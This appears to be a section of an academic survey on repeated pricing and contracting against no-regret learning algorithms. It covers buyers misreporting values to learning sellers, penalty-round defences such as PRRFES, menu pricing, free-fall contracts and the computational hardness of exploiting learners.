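A far-sighted buyer could profit by refusing good offers during the test at a price of 0.3. Suppose the buyer's value is 0.4 and the test takes up the first 333,000 of a million rounds. If the buyer always accepts, it gains 33,300 during the test and then 0.01 per round at a price of 0.39, for a total of about 40,000. If it refuses throughout the test, the seller mistakes it for a low-value buyer and charges 0.19 afterwards. The buyer then gains 0.21 per round, or about 140,000 in total.

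Those refusals count as a mistake under external regret because it is calculated with the later prices held fixed. Always buying at those prices would have earned another 33,300. This is 20 times EXP3's regret bound, so a buyer that holds out this long gives up the no-regret guarantee. A rule with a looser bound could refuse for longer, but the seller could respond with a longer test.

Economists have long studied the incentive to hide one's value, which they call the ratchet effect. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) analyses a buyer whose private value is partly revealed through trade, and a seller who may be unable to promise not to exploit what trade reveals. In the version in Liang's lecture notes on the paper, the buyer has one of two values, the seller has no production costs, and both know the number of periods.

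A small example shows how hard it is to make such a buyer reveal its value. Suppose two rounds remain, the buyer's value is 0.2 or 0.4, and it cares equally about both rounds. A high-value buyer that reveals itself in the first round will pay 0.4 in the second and gain nothing there. If it passes for a low-value buyer, it will pay 0.2 in the second round and gain 0.2. So it will reveal itself only if the first price is 0.2 or less, which a low-value buyer would accept too. With more rounds left, the first price would have to be even lower.

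Laffont and Tirole (1988) reach a similar result for a regulator that sets terms for a firm of unknown ability. Whatever scheme the regulator offers in the first period, many firms of different ability behave alike in any equilibrium. By contrast, economists can analyse one-off sales as if buyers reported their true values. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) notes that this shortcut, the revelation principle, fails in many repeated sales.

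Holding out does not guarantee a low price. A seller that expects high-value buyers to refuse won't treat a refusal as proof of a low value, and may keep its price high. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (2025) studies a market with both far-sighted buyers and naive ones, who consider only the current period. In its two-period model, having more far-sighted buyers can raise the seller's revenue. No-regret learners are closer to the naive buyers, since they respond to the terms they face without considering how their responses affect later terms.

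### Probing in other games

Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, extend probing beyond trade. Their player knows its own payoffs but not the learner's, and wants to find the commitment that earns its Stackelberg value. Earlier methods assume that the player can name any strategy and immediately see a rational opponent's response. Because a learner responds only gradually, the player in this paper repeats each strategy until that strategy makes up most of the learner's history and the learner settles on its best response.

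Each new test has to outweigh the history left by all the earlier ones, so the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of tests. Okumura's proof has the same problem. Suppose a buyer uses EXP3 with two actions and has a value of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The seller needs three tests, and to keep the total error at 0.1, the proof makes each test about 600 times as long as the one before. The game must last more than about $5 \times 10^{17}$ rounds to fit all three. A real learner might reveal its value far sooner, but the proof alone does not show that a seller could sort buyers finely by value within any realistic number of trades.

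Learners that adapt quickly are easier to probe. Some learning rules, such as online gradient descent, keep regret low over every stretch of rounds as well as over the whole game. Brown and colleagues can probe learners that use these rules in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of tests.

They also construct games in which a player can find its best commitment in polynomial time against any learner with no swap regret, but needs exponential time against a certain mean-based learner. The learner has safe actions that do fairly well against several of the other player's actions and earn the other player nothing. The mean-based learner keeps choosing these safe actions until one of the other player's actions dominates the entire history. Mean-based learners' long memory makes them easy to lure, but it can therefore also make them slow to reveal their preferences.

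Applied to trade, Brown and colleagues' method extracts the full surplus only from learners whose regret stays low at every point in the game. Okumura's proof covers all no-regret learners because a seller can refuse to trade, which lets us imagine a game that effectively ends after the test.

Brown and colleagues also calculate the most a player could earn against any no-regret learner. For every game, they construct a no-regret rule against which the player earns this maximum. The player sometimes earns less against mean-based rules, because these avoid actions that do worse than some other action no matter what the opponent does. In trade with a fixed, known value, these differences disappear, because a seller can earn almost the full surplus from any no-regret buyer by pricing just below the value.

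If a player gains so much by committing to a strategy, it may have little reason to keep learning. Brown and colleagues study two players that both use learning rules with no swap regret. In almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one of them would do better by switching to its best commitment. A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair of non-random actions where neither player can gain by changing only its own. The ultimatum game has many such equilibria, so this result doesn't settle what happens when both sides of a bargain learn.

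### When both sides learn

Kamp and colleagues study an ultimatum game in which a firm proposes a split and a worker sets the lowest offer it will accept. Both players use follow-the-regularized-leader, a rule that favours actions with high past payoffs but penalises moving away from a reference point, such as a particular offer. After each round, both see what every possible action would have earned.

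Kamp and colleagues prove that when neither side's reference point favours a particular action, the two sides approach a Nash equilibrium from any starting strategies. Their upper bound on the time this takes is a tower of exponents, too large to be useful in practice. In their simulations of this game, 8,000 rounds were always enough, including with other reference points.

The worker usually does much better than it would against a proposer that never budges. With offers in steps of 1/30, a step size of 0.5 and neutral reference points, the worker ended up with 13% to 33% of the pie, depending on the starting strategies. Across all the ultimatum game simulations, its share ranged from 5% to 80%.

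The worker gets more because the firm is also learning, and even a small risk of refusal can support a higher offer. Suppose the highest threshold the worker still uses is 10/30. If the firm offers 10/30, it keeps 20/30 for certain. If it offers 9/30, it keeps 21/30, but only when the worker is using a lower threshold. So the firm has no reason to cut its offer as long as the worker uses the 10/30 threshold at least 1 time in 21. Each low offer the firm makes reduces the probability that the worker uses that threshold. If the firm settles on 10/30 before the probability falls below 1 in 21, the worker keeps a third of the pie. Otherwise the firm starts to prefer lower offers, the worker eventually abandons the threshold, and the same process repeats at 9/30.

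The settings of the two learning rules can thus decide how they split the pie. When Kamp and colleagues used small step sizes, which the no-regret guarantee requires over long horizons, the split usually settled at the lower of the two reference points. A rule's reference point therefore determines the price, though someone who deploys the rule might treat it as a technical detail. When Kamp and colleagues also let both sides choose their starting strategies to their own advantage, with neutral reference points, the firm could secure 80% of the pie and the worker 20%.

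They also simulated a two-round bargaining game in which a worker that refuses the first offer can make a counteroffer. Delay shrinks the pie to 10%, 55% or 90% of its original size, depending on the simulation. The more it shrinks, the less a counteroffer is worth, which lowers the worker's best outcome. Both sides learned to make threats. Some workers learned to refuse any offer below the equilibrium one and follow the refusal with a counteroffer that was their best response to the firm's strategy. Some firms threatened to reject counteroffers even when accepting would have benefited them.

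These threats work because the other side is still adjusting to them. If the firm instead stuck to a low offer and rejected every counteroffer, a no-regret worker would earn nothing by refusing and would eventually accept.

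## Deceiving a seller that learns its prices

So far, the seller has planned against a buyer that learns. But sellers also use software to set prices, and a buyer who understands how it adjusts them can plan against it. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this problem for online advertising exchanges, where many auctions attract only one bidder. The reserve price then works as a take-it-or-leave-it price, and the same advertiser may face such prices thousands of times a day.

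### Teaching the seller a low price

Suppose the buyer's value is fixed and the seller uses any no-regret rule to choose its price. If the buyer truthfully accepts every price up to its value, the seller soon charges close to that value. But the buyer can refuse every price above some tiny amount. Higher prices then earn the seller nothing, so it learns to charge the tiny amount, and it learns this sooner if its regret is lower.

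For example, suppose the buyer's value is 0.4 and the seller chooses between prices of 0.05 and 0.35 in each of a million rounds. The seller uses multiplicative weights with the step size from the ultimatum game, about 0.00083, and sees after each round what both prices would have earned.

| Buyer's behaviour | Price the seller settles on | Seller's income | Buyer's gain | Seller's external regret |
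|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts both prices | 0.35 | 349,000 | 51,000 | 830 |
| Refuses 0.35 | 0.05 | 49,000 | 344,000 | 830 |

The deceptive buyer has to refuse about 17,000 offers. After 53,000 rounds the seller charges 0.05 nine times out of ten, and from then on the buyer gets the item for an eighth of its value. The seller's regret is no higher than it would be with a truthful buyer, because external regret is calculated with the buyer's refusals held fixed, and 0.05 is the better price if nobody will ever pay 0.35.

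### Strategic regret

Policy regret, which accounts for the other side's reactions to the learner's moves, doesn't help here. The deceptive buyer refuses 0.35 whatever the seller did earlier. If the seller had always charged 0.35, this buyer would always have refused, so policy regret is also about 830.

What both measures miss is that the buyer chose its policy because the seller was learning. Against a seller that had committed to 0.35 for good, refusing would have been pointless. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's income with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. For a fixed value $v$, strategic regret is

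$$T v - \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\, p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, and $a_t$ is 1 if the buyer accepts and 0 if it refuses. The seller announces its pricing rule in advance, and the buyer gives whatever answers maximise its own total gain. In the example, strategic regret is about 351,000. If the buyer's value changes from round to round, the benchmark is $T$ times the Myerson revenue.

This is a better measure because the seller could have earned nearly all of the benchmark by always posting a price just below $v$. It is also demanding, since the benchmark is the whole surplus when the value is fixed, so a seller with low strategic regret leaves the buyer almost nothing.

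### Why the buyer has to be impatient

Amin and colleagues multiply the buyer's gain in round $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and leave the seller's income undiscounted. The sum of these weights, $T_\gamma$, is the buyer's effective horizon. In a long game it is about $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 rounds when $\gamma$ is 0.95. Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are less patient than the sites selling the space; for example, an ad for a film is almost worthless long after the release. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, add that the discount can also represent a buyer's uncertainty about whether it will take part in later rounds.

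Amin and colleagues prove that for every pricing rule, some buyer causes strategic regret of at least $T_\gamma/12$. If the buyer doesn't discount, $T_\gamma = T$, so this regret averages at least $1/12$ per round however long the seller learns.

A buyer can deceive a seller that learns its prices by imitating a buyer with a lower value. Suppose the buyer's value is 0.2 or 0.4 and the buyer doesn't discount future rounds. Let $x$ be the share of rounds in which a low-value buyer gets the item. It pays at most $0.2x$ per round on average, so the seller misses out on at least $0.2(1-x)$. A high-value buyer can copy all its answers and keep a surplus of at least $0.2x$ per round, which the seller loses. Whatever $x$ is, at least one of these two losses is 0.1 or more per round. This bound doesn't apply to a seller facing a no-regret buyer, as Okumura showed, because that buyer won't keep refusing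 good offers to appear to have a low value.

The seller's best pricing strategy depends on how patient the buyer is compared with the seller. Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, discount both sides and assume that the seller knows the distribution of values. If both discount equally, no learning rule beats charging the Myerson price in every round. If the buyer is less patient, the seller earns more by adjusting its prices to the buyer's answers. If the buyer is more patient, the seller can beat the constant price without learning, by demanding one large payment in the first round for all the goods to come so that it doesn't have to wait for its money.

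### Lowering the price slowly

In Amin and colleagues' simplest defence, the seller starts at a price of 1 and cuts it by a small percentage after each refusal. Once the buyer accepts a price, the seller keeps it for the rest of the game. For a game of a million rounds, they recommend cutting the price by about 0.1% after each refusal.

A buyer with value 0.4 has to wait about 917 rounds for the price to fall to its value. With each refusal after that, the buyer gives up a trade and lowers later prices by only 0.0004. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the buyer starts buying at a price of about 0.393, after about 936 refusals. The seller loses about 7,800 out of 400,000, mostly because the final price is slightly below the buyer's value.

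Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, prove that any rule of this kind has regret at least on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, even when the buyer is truthful. If the seller cuts the price in small steps, it loses many rounds before the buyer accepts, and if it cuts in large steps, the price can fall well below what the buyer would have paid.

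### Separating tests from sales

The second defence of Amin and colleagues works when the buyer's value changes each round. The seller divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, it first offers every price a set number of times, then charges the price that earned the most until the phase ends. With four prices and a typical setting, a phase of 1,048,576 rounds begins with 1,024 trials of each price, so the seller charges the price that earned the most for the remaining 99.6% of the phase.

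During the long second part, the buyer's answers don't affect later prices, so it has no reason to lie. It can still lie during the trials, but to lower the later price it has to refuse many good offers, most of them hundreds of rounds before the lower price arrives. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a gain 1,024 rounds away is worth about 0.00003 of the same gain today. To deter this lying, the trials have to be longer than accurate estimates alone would require.

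The proof requires the chance of a sale to change smoothly with the price. Otherwise, two nearly equal prices could bring the seller very different incomes, and the buyer could greatly reduce the seller's income by lying, at little loss to itself.

A similar plan ruined the buyer that Okumura studied. That buyer tested its options and then committed to buying at whatever price the seller named. A seller that commits to a price does not run that risk, because the buyer can only accept or refuse that price.

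### Re-offering a refused price

When the buyer's value is fixed, the seller can find it quickly by binary search, but the buyer can easily mislead the seller. If a buyer with value 0.9 refuses the opening price of 0.5, the search never tries a higher price. Mohri and Muñoz Medina instead have the seller offer a refused price for a total of $r$ rounds before lowering it. Because the buyer discounts later gains, it will either accept at once or refuse all $r$ times.

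Take a seller who knows that the value is 0.2 or 0.4 and tests it with a price of 0.3. If the buyer accepts, the price is 0.39 from then on. If it refuses all $r$ offers, the price drops to 0.19. In a long game, a buyer with value 0.4 compares

$$\underbrace{0.1 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,0.01}_{\text{accept}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{\gamma^{r}}{1-\gamma}\,0.21}_{\text{refuse } r \text{ times}}.$$

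| Buyer's discount factor | Gain from accepting | Gain from refusing if $r = 1$ | Smallest $r$ that makes lying unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 3.99 | 53 |
| 0.99 | 1.09 | 20.79 | 295 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 2,100 | about 30,400 |
| 1 (a million rounds) | 10,000 | 210,000 | about 952,000 |

When $\gamma = 0.95$ and only one refusal is needed, lying earns the buyer almost 14 times as much as accepting. When 53 are needed, lying no longer earns more. The seller also has to impose the penalty on buyers whose value really is 0.2, and it loses 53 sales by doing so, however long the game lasts. The penalty works because it takes away early trades, which matter most to the buyer, while the seller makes nearly all its money later. Without discounting, the seller would have to hold the refused price for 95% of the game.

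The third row may be the most realistic for advertising. An advertiser that faces 1,000 auctions a day and values a gain next week half as much as one today has a discount factor of about 0.9999 per auction. The penalty for a single refusal then lasts a month.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina add penalty rounds to a faster search that Kleinberg and Leighton published in 2003. A refusal costs the seller the whole sale, while a price slightly too low costs it only a little revenue, so the search climbs in small steps from prices the buyer has already accepted. Suppose a truthful buyer values the item at 0.4. The seller first tries 0.5, which the buyer refuses. It then raises the price in steps of 1/4, and the buyer accepts 0.25 but refuses 0.5. Next it uses steps of 1/16, and the buyer accepts 0.3125 and 0.375 but refuses 0.4375. Each step size is the square of the last, so the buyer refuses at most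 six prices in a million rounds.

For $\gamma = 0.95$ and a million rounds, the paper's formula sets $r$ at about 270 penalty rounds per refusal, so the penalties can take up about 1,600 rounds in total. The formula gives far more than 53 rounds per refusal because the rule must also deter buyers whose value is barely above the price and who give up almost nothing by refusing. The number of penalty rounds per refusal grows with $\log T$, and total regret grows with $\log T \log\log T$. To choose $r$, the seller needs to know the length of the game and a limit on the buyer's patience.

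### Letting the price climb again

A seller on an exchange rarely knows how many rounds a buyer will stay. Drutsa (2017), in *Horizon-Independent Optimal Pricing in Repeated Auctions with Truthful and Strategic Buyers*, looked for pricing rules that work without this knowledge. Binary search and similar methods fail, with or without penalty rounds, because they never again charge more than a price the buyer has refused. A buyer can then secure a permanent discount with a few early lies, and the seller's loss grows in proportion to $T$.

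Drutsa's rule, called PRRFES, keeps the penalty rounds but can return to higher prices. It works in phases:

1. The seller raises the price in equal steps until the buyer refuses.
2. It repeats the refused price for the penalty rounds.
3. If the buyer keeps refusing, the seller goes back to the last accepted price and charges it for a set number of rounds, which grows very quickly from phase to phase.
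4. It then starts climbing again from that price, in much smaller steps, and may pass the price the buyer refused.

A lie now gets the buyer only a temporary discount. The seller can tolerate small lies by buyers whose value is just above the price, so the number of penalty rounds no longer has to grow with the length of the game. Strategic regret is of order $\log\log T$, the best order any posted-price rule can achieve even against truthful buyers.

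*On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) tightens the guarantee. With 72 penalty rounds, $\gamma = 0.95$ and a value of 0.4, its bound on the seller's loss is about 207 over a million rounds and 240 over a trillion. The rule can also work with as few as 59 penalty rounds. The paper also gives a version whose price starts at zero and never falls, with a loss of the same order if $\gamma$ is above about 0.62. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2020) extends the $\log\log T$ guarantee to auctions with several strategic bidders.

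### Offering two options instead of one price

*The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) removes the dependence on $T$. Instead of one price, the seller offers two options and learns from the buyer's choice. For example, if the seller knows that the buyer's value is between 0.2 and 0.4, it offers the item for 0.22, or an 80% chance of the item for 0.16. The buyer gains more from the first option if its value is above 0.3 and more from the second if its value is below 0.3. The second option could also be a lower tier of service at a lower price.

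The seller repeats the menu for a whole phase, then narrows the range and adjusts the options. If the buyer switches between options within a phase, the seller permanently stops trading with it. The menu's advantage over a posted price is that the seller keeps earning while it learns. With a range of 0.2 to 0.4, it earns at least 0.16 per round, whereas a refused price earns nothing.

Strategic regret is then at most a constant times $T_\gamma$, however long the game. Since $\log\log T$ hardly grows, this improvement will rarely matter much to a seller with an impatient buyer. Zuo's lower bound is more important. It proves that a seller still loses at least on the order of $T_\gamma$ if it uses menus, or if it asks the buyer to report its value at the start and commits to terms for every possible report. A better learning method therefore can't solve the problem of a fully patient buyer.

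### Sellers that cannot commit

All these defences rely on the seller keeping to the rule it announced. A seller that has watched a buyer refuse a price of 0.3 ten times will be tempted to drop the price early, and a buyer who expects this will hold out. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* studies such a seller in an endless game where both sides discount equally. It cites an earlier result that when buyers are far-sighted, their values can be as low as zero, and the discount factor is at least 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which the seller gives the item away in every round.

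That free-item equilibrium exists if every buyer is far-sighted, but not if some buyers are naive and accept any price up to their value. With naive buyers present, the paper finds other equilibria in which the seller does learn. For a natural family of these, it proves that revenue is at least a constant fraction of what a seller able to commit could earn. The fraction doesn't depend on how rare the naive buyers are, although the guarantee weakens as the discount factor approaches 1.

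Buyers can also mislead a seller by misreporting the personal details it uses to set individual prices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that standard pricing rules then charge too little, and that more data doesn't correct the error because the buyers are responding to the rule itself. If the seller knows what it costs buyers to misreport, it can allow for the distortion and reduce its regret to order $\sqrt{T}$. In *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, Huh and Kandasamy (2025) consider several recurring buyers who may lower their sealed bids to reduce future prices. For any chosen margin $\varepsilon$, their method keeps the seller's regret to about $\varepsilon$ per round in the long run, in every Nash equilibrium between the buyers.

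### When the buyer sets the price

In *Pricing a Low-regret Seller* (Heidari, Mahdian and colleagues, 2016), the buyer sets the price instead of the seller. The buyer is an advertising exchange, and the seller is a website publisher with ad space. For each ad slot, the publisher uses a no-regret rule to choose between this exchange and a competitor before seeing either price. The exchange never sees the competitor's prices, which come from a fixed distribution with an unknown average.

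The exchange wants to pay just above the competitor's average price, and it finds that price by watching how often the publisher picks it. It offers a price in the middle of the possible range for many rounds. If the publisher picks the exchange more than half the time, the price is probably above the average or only slightly below it, so the exchange discards the top third of the range. Otherwise it discards the bottom third. It then repeats the test on the remaining range, using more rounds each time because the publisher takes longer to notice a smaller difference in price. If the publisher's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the exchange's shortfall grows like $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms. In the long run, the exchange gets almost every slot for little more than the competitor's average price.

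Heidari and colleagues simulated a million rounds in which the slot was worth 1 to the exchange and the competitor paid 0.3 on average. An exchange that knew this average could have earned about 700,000.

| Exchange's pricing method | Rounds in which the publisher chose the competitor | Exchange's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 61,110 | 74,817 |
| Small price changes after every round | 8,585 | 15,236 |
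| Standard no-regret rule (EXP3.P) | 840,149 | 587,196 |

The method with small changes has no proven guarantee. It raises the price after each refusal and lowers it by a smaller percentage after each sale. With either of the first two methods, the exchange keeps most of the surplus, and the publisher earns little more than the competitor would have paid.

The guarantee depends on the competitor's prices following a fixed distribution. If the competitor copies the exchange's pricing method, the publisher can choose between the two by coin toss each time and have no regret, and the exchange loses half the slots.

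The exchange did worst when it chose prices with EXP3.P, a no-regret rule. The rule kept switching prices before the publisher, which also used EXP3.P, had time to respond to any of them.

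## What limits how much a counterparty can take

The attacks described so far assume a counterparty that knows the learner's rule and how long the game will last, and can work out a good plan. Its gain may shrink if it lacks any of these. The game matters even more, because in some games a learner has very little to lose however much the counterparty knows.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

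In a zero-sum game, let $V$ be the game's value, the average payoff per round that the counterparty can guarantee itself. Whatever moves the counterparty makes, some fixed action would have cost the learner at most $V$ per round. A learner with regret $R_T$ therefore loses at most $VT + R_T$ in total, and the counterparty wins exactly what the learner loses. So

$$VT \;\le\; \text{the counterparty's best total} \;\le\; VT + R_T.$$

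For multiplicative weights with two actions, $R_T$ is at most about 1,665 over a million rounds, or less than 0.002 per round.

*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) examines how much of this margin a counterparty can collect if it knows the learner's rule. It studies follow-the-regularized-leader rules, which include multiplicative weights, and identifies two ways for the counterparty to profit. Both are easy to see in matching pennies, which *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) compares to a penalty kick.

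A kicker aims left or right while a goalkeeper dives left or right. The keeper wins 1 from the kicker by guessing the side and loses 1 otherwise. The game's value is zero, which the kicker can guarantee by choosing each side half the time. Suppose the keeper can also stand still, which always loses 1. A keeper that starts with equal weights stands still a third of the time at first, and the kicker profits until the keeper learns not to. With multiplicative weights and step size $\eta$, the kicker gains about $0.4/\eta$ in total, or about 390 over a million rounds at the step size with the lowest regret bound. This total hardly depends on how much standing still loses, because the keeper takes longer to drop an option that loses less. In general, a fixed strategy gains on the order of the number of suboptimal actions divided by $\eta$.

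If the keeper can only dive left or right, both dives do equally well against a kicker who mixes evenly, and this gain disappears. The kicker can still gain by alternating between left and right. After a kick to the left, the keeper is slightly more likely to dive left, so the next kick, to the right, succeeds slightly more than half the time. That kick returns the keeper to even odds, and the cycle repeats. The kicker gains about $\eta$ on every second kick, or $\eta T/2$ in total, which is about 420 over a million rounds.

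Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that in large games with random payoffs, alternating play almost always gains on the order of $\eta T$. But the constant in their guarantee is less than a trillionth when each side has ten actions.

A learner can't avoid both losses by changing its step size $\eta$, since small steps make it slow to drop bad actions and large steps make it overreact to each move. Over $T$ rounds, the sum of the two losses is smallest when $\eta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and this smallest sum grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

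Trade is different because either side can refuse, so neither can guarantee itself more than zero. If the buyer's value is $v$ and the seller has no costs, the argument above shows only that the seller earns at most $vT + R_T$. This limit allows the seller to take the entire surplus, and the seller's gain from exploiting the learner can grow in proportion to $T$. For example, the luring auction with two bids beat the best fixed price by $T/12$, about 83,000 over a million rounds.

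### Noisy payoffs and shrinking steps

The penalty-kick calculations assume the keeper has exact records and a constant step size. Real learners often work from estimates, and a rule built for an unknown number of rounds usually takes smaller steps over time. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis therefore add random errors to the learner's payoff totals, which the counterparty never sees. The errors may be correlated across actions and rounds, but they must become negligible relative to the number of rounds. The step size also shrinks, though more slowly than $1/t$.

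Shrinking steps help against a counterparty that plays one fixed strategy, because the learner's early steps are large and it drops bad actions quickly. If the counterparty chooses its strategy without regard to the horizon, its total gain stays below a constant no matter how long the game lasts. For multiplicative weights, this holds when the step size falls like $t^{-\rho}$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and the errors have zero mean and finite variance. The errors can be new in each round or build up from independent increments.

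The kicker can still gain by alternating sides. Noise makes each dive harder to predict, but a kick to the left still makes a dive to the left more likely on average. The kicker's gain grows at least as fast as the sum of the step sizes, which is on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ when the step sizes fall like $1/\sqrt{t}$. This requires the keeper to keep responding, in a stable way, to small changes in its totals. If errors build up faster than the steps shrink, the keeper may end up diving to the same side almost every time, and one more kick then has little effect on where it dives.

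The kicker may also profit from how often the keeper dives each way. When both dives are equally good, the noise and the learning rule together determine how often the keeper picks each one. If the keeper favours the left on average, the kicker can aim right slightly more often and gain at least on the order of $1/\eta_T$, where $\eta_T$ is the final step size. To do this, the kicker has to know the rule and its step sizes and estimate the keeper's average behaviour accurately, but it doesn't need to know the horizon.

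Noise is no defence in trade either, since both the luring auction and Okumura's test of the buyer's value succeed against EXP3.

### Not knowing when the game ends

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies an employer who sees only whether a project succeeds and pays a worker a share of the proceeds. Success is worth 1 to the employer, and the worker chooses its effort with a mean-based rule.

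| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

A share of 1/3 is just enough to get medium effort, and 2/3 is just enough to get high effort. Each leaves the employer with an average of 1/3 per round, which is 4,000 over 12,000 rounds, and no other fixed share leaves the employer with more.

The employer can earn more by paying 2/3 (or very slightly more) for the first 6,000 rounds and nothing after that. In the first half, the worker makes a high effort, and the employer earns 2,000. By then, high and medium effort each have a total payoff of 1,000 for the worker. Without pay, high effort loses 1/2 per round and medium effort loses only 1/6, so the worker switches to medium effort. The total for medium effort takes another 6,000 rounds to fall to zero, and the worker keeps working for free until then. The employer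 earns another 3,000 in this half, which brings its total to 5,000, and the worker ends with nothing.

Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract, because the worker falls through its effort levels once pay stops. They prove that when the employer can only pay a share of the proceeds, no other schedule guarantees more against a mean-based worker. The best free-fall contract is easy to compute. If the employer can use more complex contracts, other schedules can do better. In one example with four effort levels and four outcomes, the best free-fall contract earns the employer at most 0.753 per round, while another schedule earns at least 0.764.

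The employer has to know when the relationship will end. If it ends at round 6,000, the employer has earned no more than it would have with a fixed share. If it continues past round 12,000, the worker stops making any effort, and by round 15,000 the employer has lost its advantage over a fixed share.

A more careful schedule can reduce this risk but can't remove it. Suppose the employer knows only that the game will last between $T$ and $\gamma T$ rounds. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, for any percentage advantage over the best fixed contract, if $\gamma$ is large enough, no schedule, even a random one, can guarantee that advantage at every possible end date. The employer's extra profit comes from using up the worker's record of good pay, which costs money to rebuild. Some small advantage remains for any finite $\gamma$, as long as the employer would have had one with a known horizon.

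The luring auction has a similar weakness. In the example with 12,000 rounds, the seller is behind the best fixed price until round 8,000, so it does worse than that price if trading stops earlier. A seller that charges just below a known, fixed value doesn't need to know when trading will end.

### Computing the best plan

Auctions and simple contracts have enough structure for researchers to work out the best plan, or one close to it. In other games, finding a near-optimal plan may take too long. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove this for a counterparty facing a learner that uses multiplicative weights. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that no polynomial-time method can always get within $cT$ of the best possible total over $T$ rounds. In some games, a counterparty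 using such a method therefore falls short by a fixed amount per round on average, even if it knows the learner's rule and payoffs exactly.

The proof converts a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which every road has length 1 or 2, into a game. The order of the counterparty's actions corresponds to the order in which the salesman visits the cities, so a near-optimal plan would give a near-optimal tour. In that version, finding a tour is known to be hard only if it must be within about 0.1% of the best one, so the proof may not rule out a counterparty coming very close to the best plan.

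*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to any fixed, deterministic mean-based rule that drops trailing actions quickly enough. A rule is deterministic if the history fully determines its probabilities. Finding a near-optimal plan remains hard even when the counterparty can randomise in every round, which makes many one-shot problems easier.

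In one game, the counterparty activates points in a network and later collects rewards from them. If it activates two linked points, the learner has actions that limit the reward. The counterparty therefore needs a large set of points with no links between them, and even telling apart networks whose largest such sets differ in size by a factor of 128 is NP-hard. The problem is much easier in zero-sum games, where a counterparty that best responds to the learner's current probabilities in every round gets within the learner's regret bound of the best possible total.

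These results give a learner in a market little protection. They concern worst-case games in which the number of actions grows with the horizon, and Assos and colleagues list efficient methods for auctions, contracts and games with two actions per player. A counterparty may also settle for less than the best strategy. It can use linear programming to find the strategy that earns its Stackelberg value, and in trade with a known, fixed value, that strategy takes nearly the whole surplus.

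### Incomplete knowledge of the learner

*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that a player who knows neither the learner's rule nor its goals cannot steer every no-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome. Okumura's seller succeeds without knowing the buyer's value because it knows the list of possible values, a bound on the buyer's regret, and that the buyer gains its value minus the price.

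Handina and colleagues study a counterparty that has a prediction about the learner, for example from a machine-learning model. One kind of prediction is a simulator, a program that takes any history of play and predicts the learner's next move. With a sufficiently accurate simulator, the counterparty can find its best commitment in a polynomial number of rounds, counting simulated ones, even where Brown and colleagues' player would need exponentially many. This makes sense because the counterparty can start each simulated test with an empty history. A counterparty would have such a simulator if it could run a copy of the learner's software with a good estimate of the learner's payoffs.

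Predictions can also be wrong, but in a game with two actions per player, the counterparty can easily check them. Handina and colleagues give an example where the best commitment is to play the first action two thirds of the time, but a slightly wrong estimate of the learner's payoffs gives 70%. The counterparty can try 65% and 75%. If the learner responds differently to the two, the best commitment lies between them and the prediction was nearly right. Otherwise, the counterparty can ignore the prediction and use a no-regret rule of its own.

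This approach provably fails in some larger games, where no method can guarantee, against every no-regret learner, both close to the Stackelberg value when the prediction is good and no regret when it is bad. Even against learners that keep their regret low over every long stretch of rounds, checking a prediction can take as long as finding the answer without one. A seller with a guess about one buyer's value is closer to the easy case, since it can test a price on either side of the guess.

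### When both sides gain

The free-fall contract leaves the worker with nothing, but whether this is a loss depends on which contract the worker would have had instead. A steady share of 2/3 would have given the worker 2,000 over 12,000 rounds, while a steady share of 1/3 would also have given it nothing. The employer earns the same from either steady share.

Guruganesh and colleagues also prove that in some contract problems, both sides do better than under the best fixed contract. The same principle applies in the following example. Low, medium and high effort bring in 1, 5 and 15 on average and cost the worker 0.2, 3.6 and 13.1. The best fixed contract pays the worker 20% of what the work brings in, and the worker chooses low effort. The employer earns 0.8 per round and the worker gains nothing. Medium effort would require a share of 85% and high effort 95%, and either would leave the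 employer with only 0.75.

Suppose there are 19,000 rounds, and the employer pays 95% for the first 17,000 and nothing for the last 2,000. The worker puts in high effort while paid and medium effort for free after that.

| Contract | Employer's total | Worker's total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% throughout | 15,200 | 0 |
| 95% for 17,000 rounds, then nothing | 22,750 | 12,350 |

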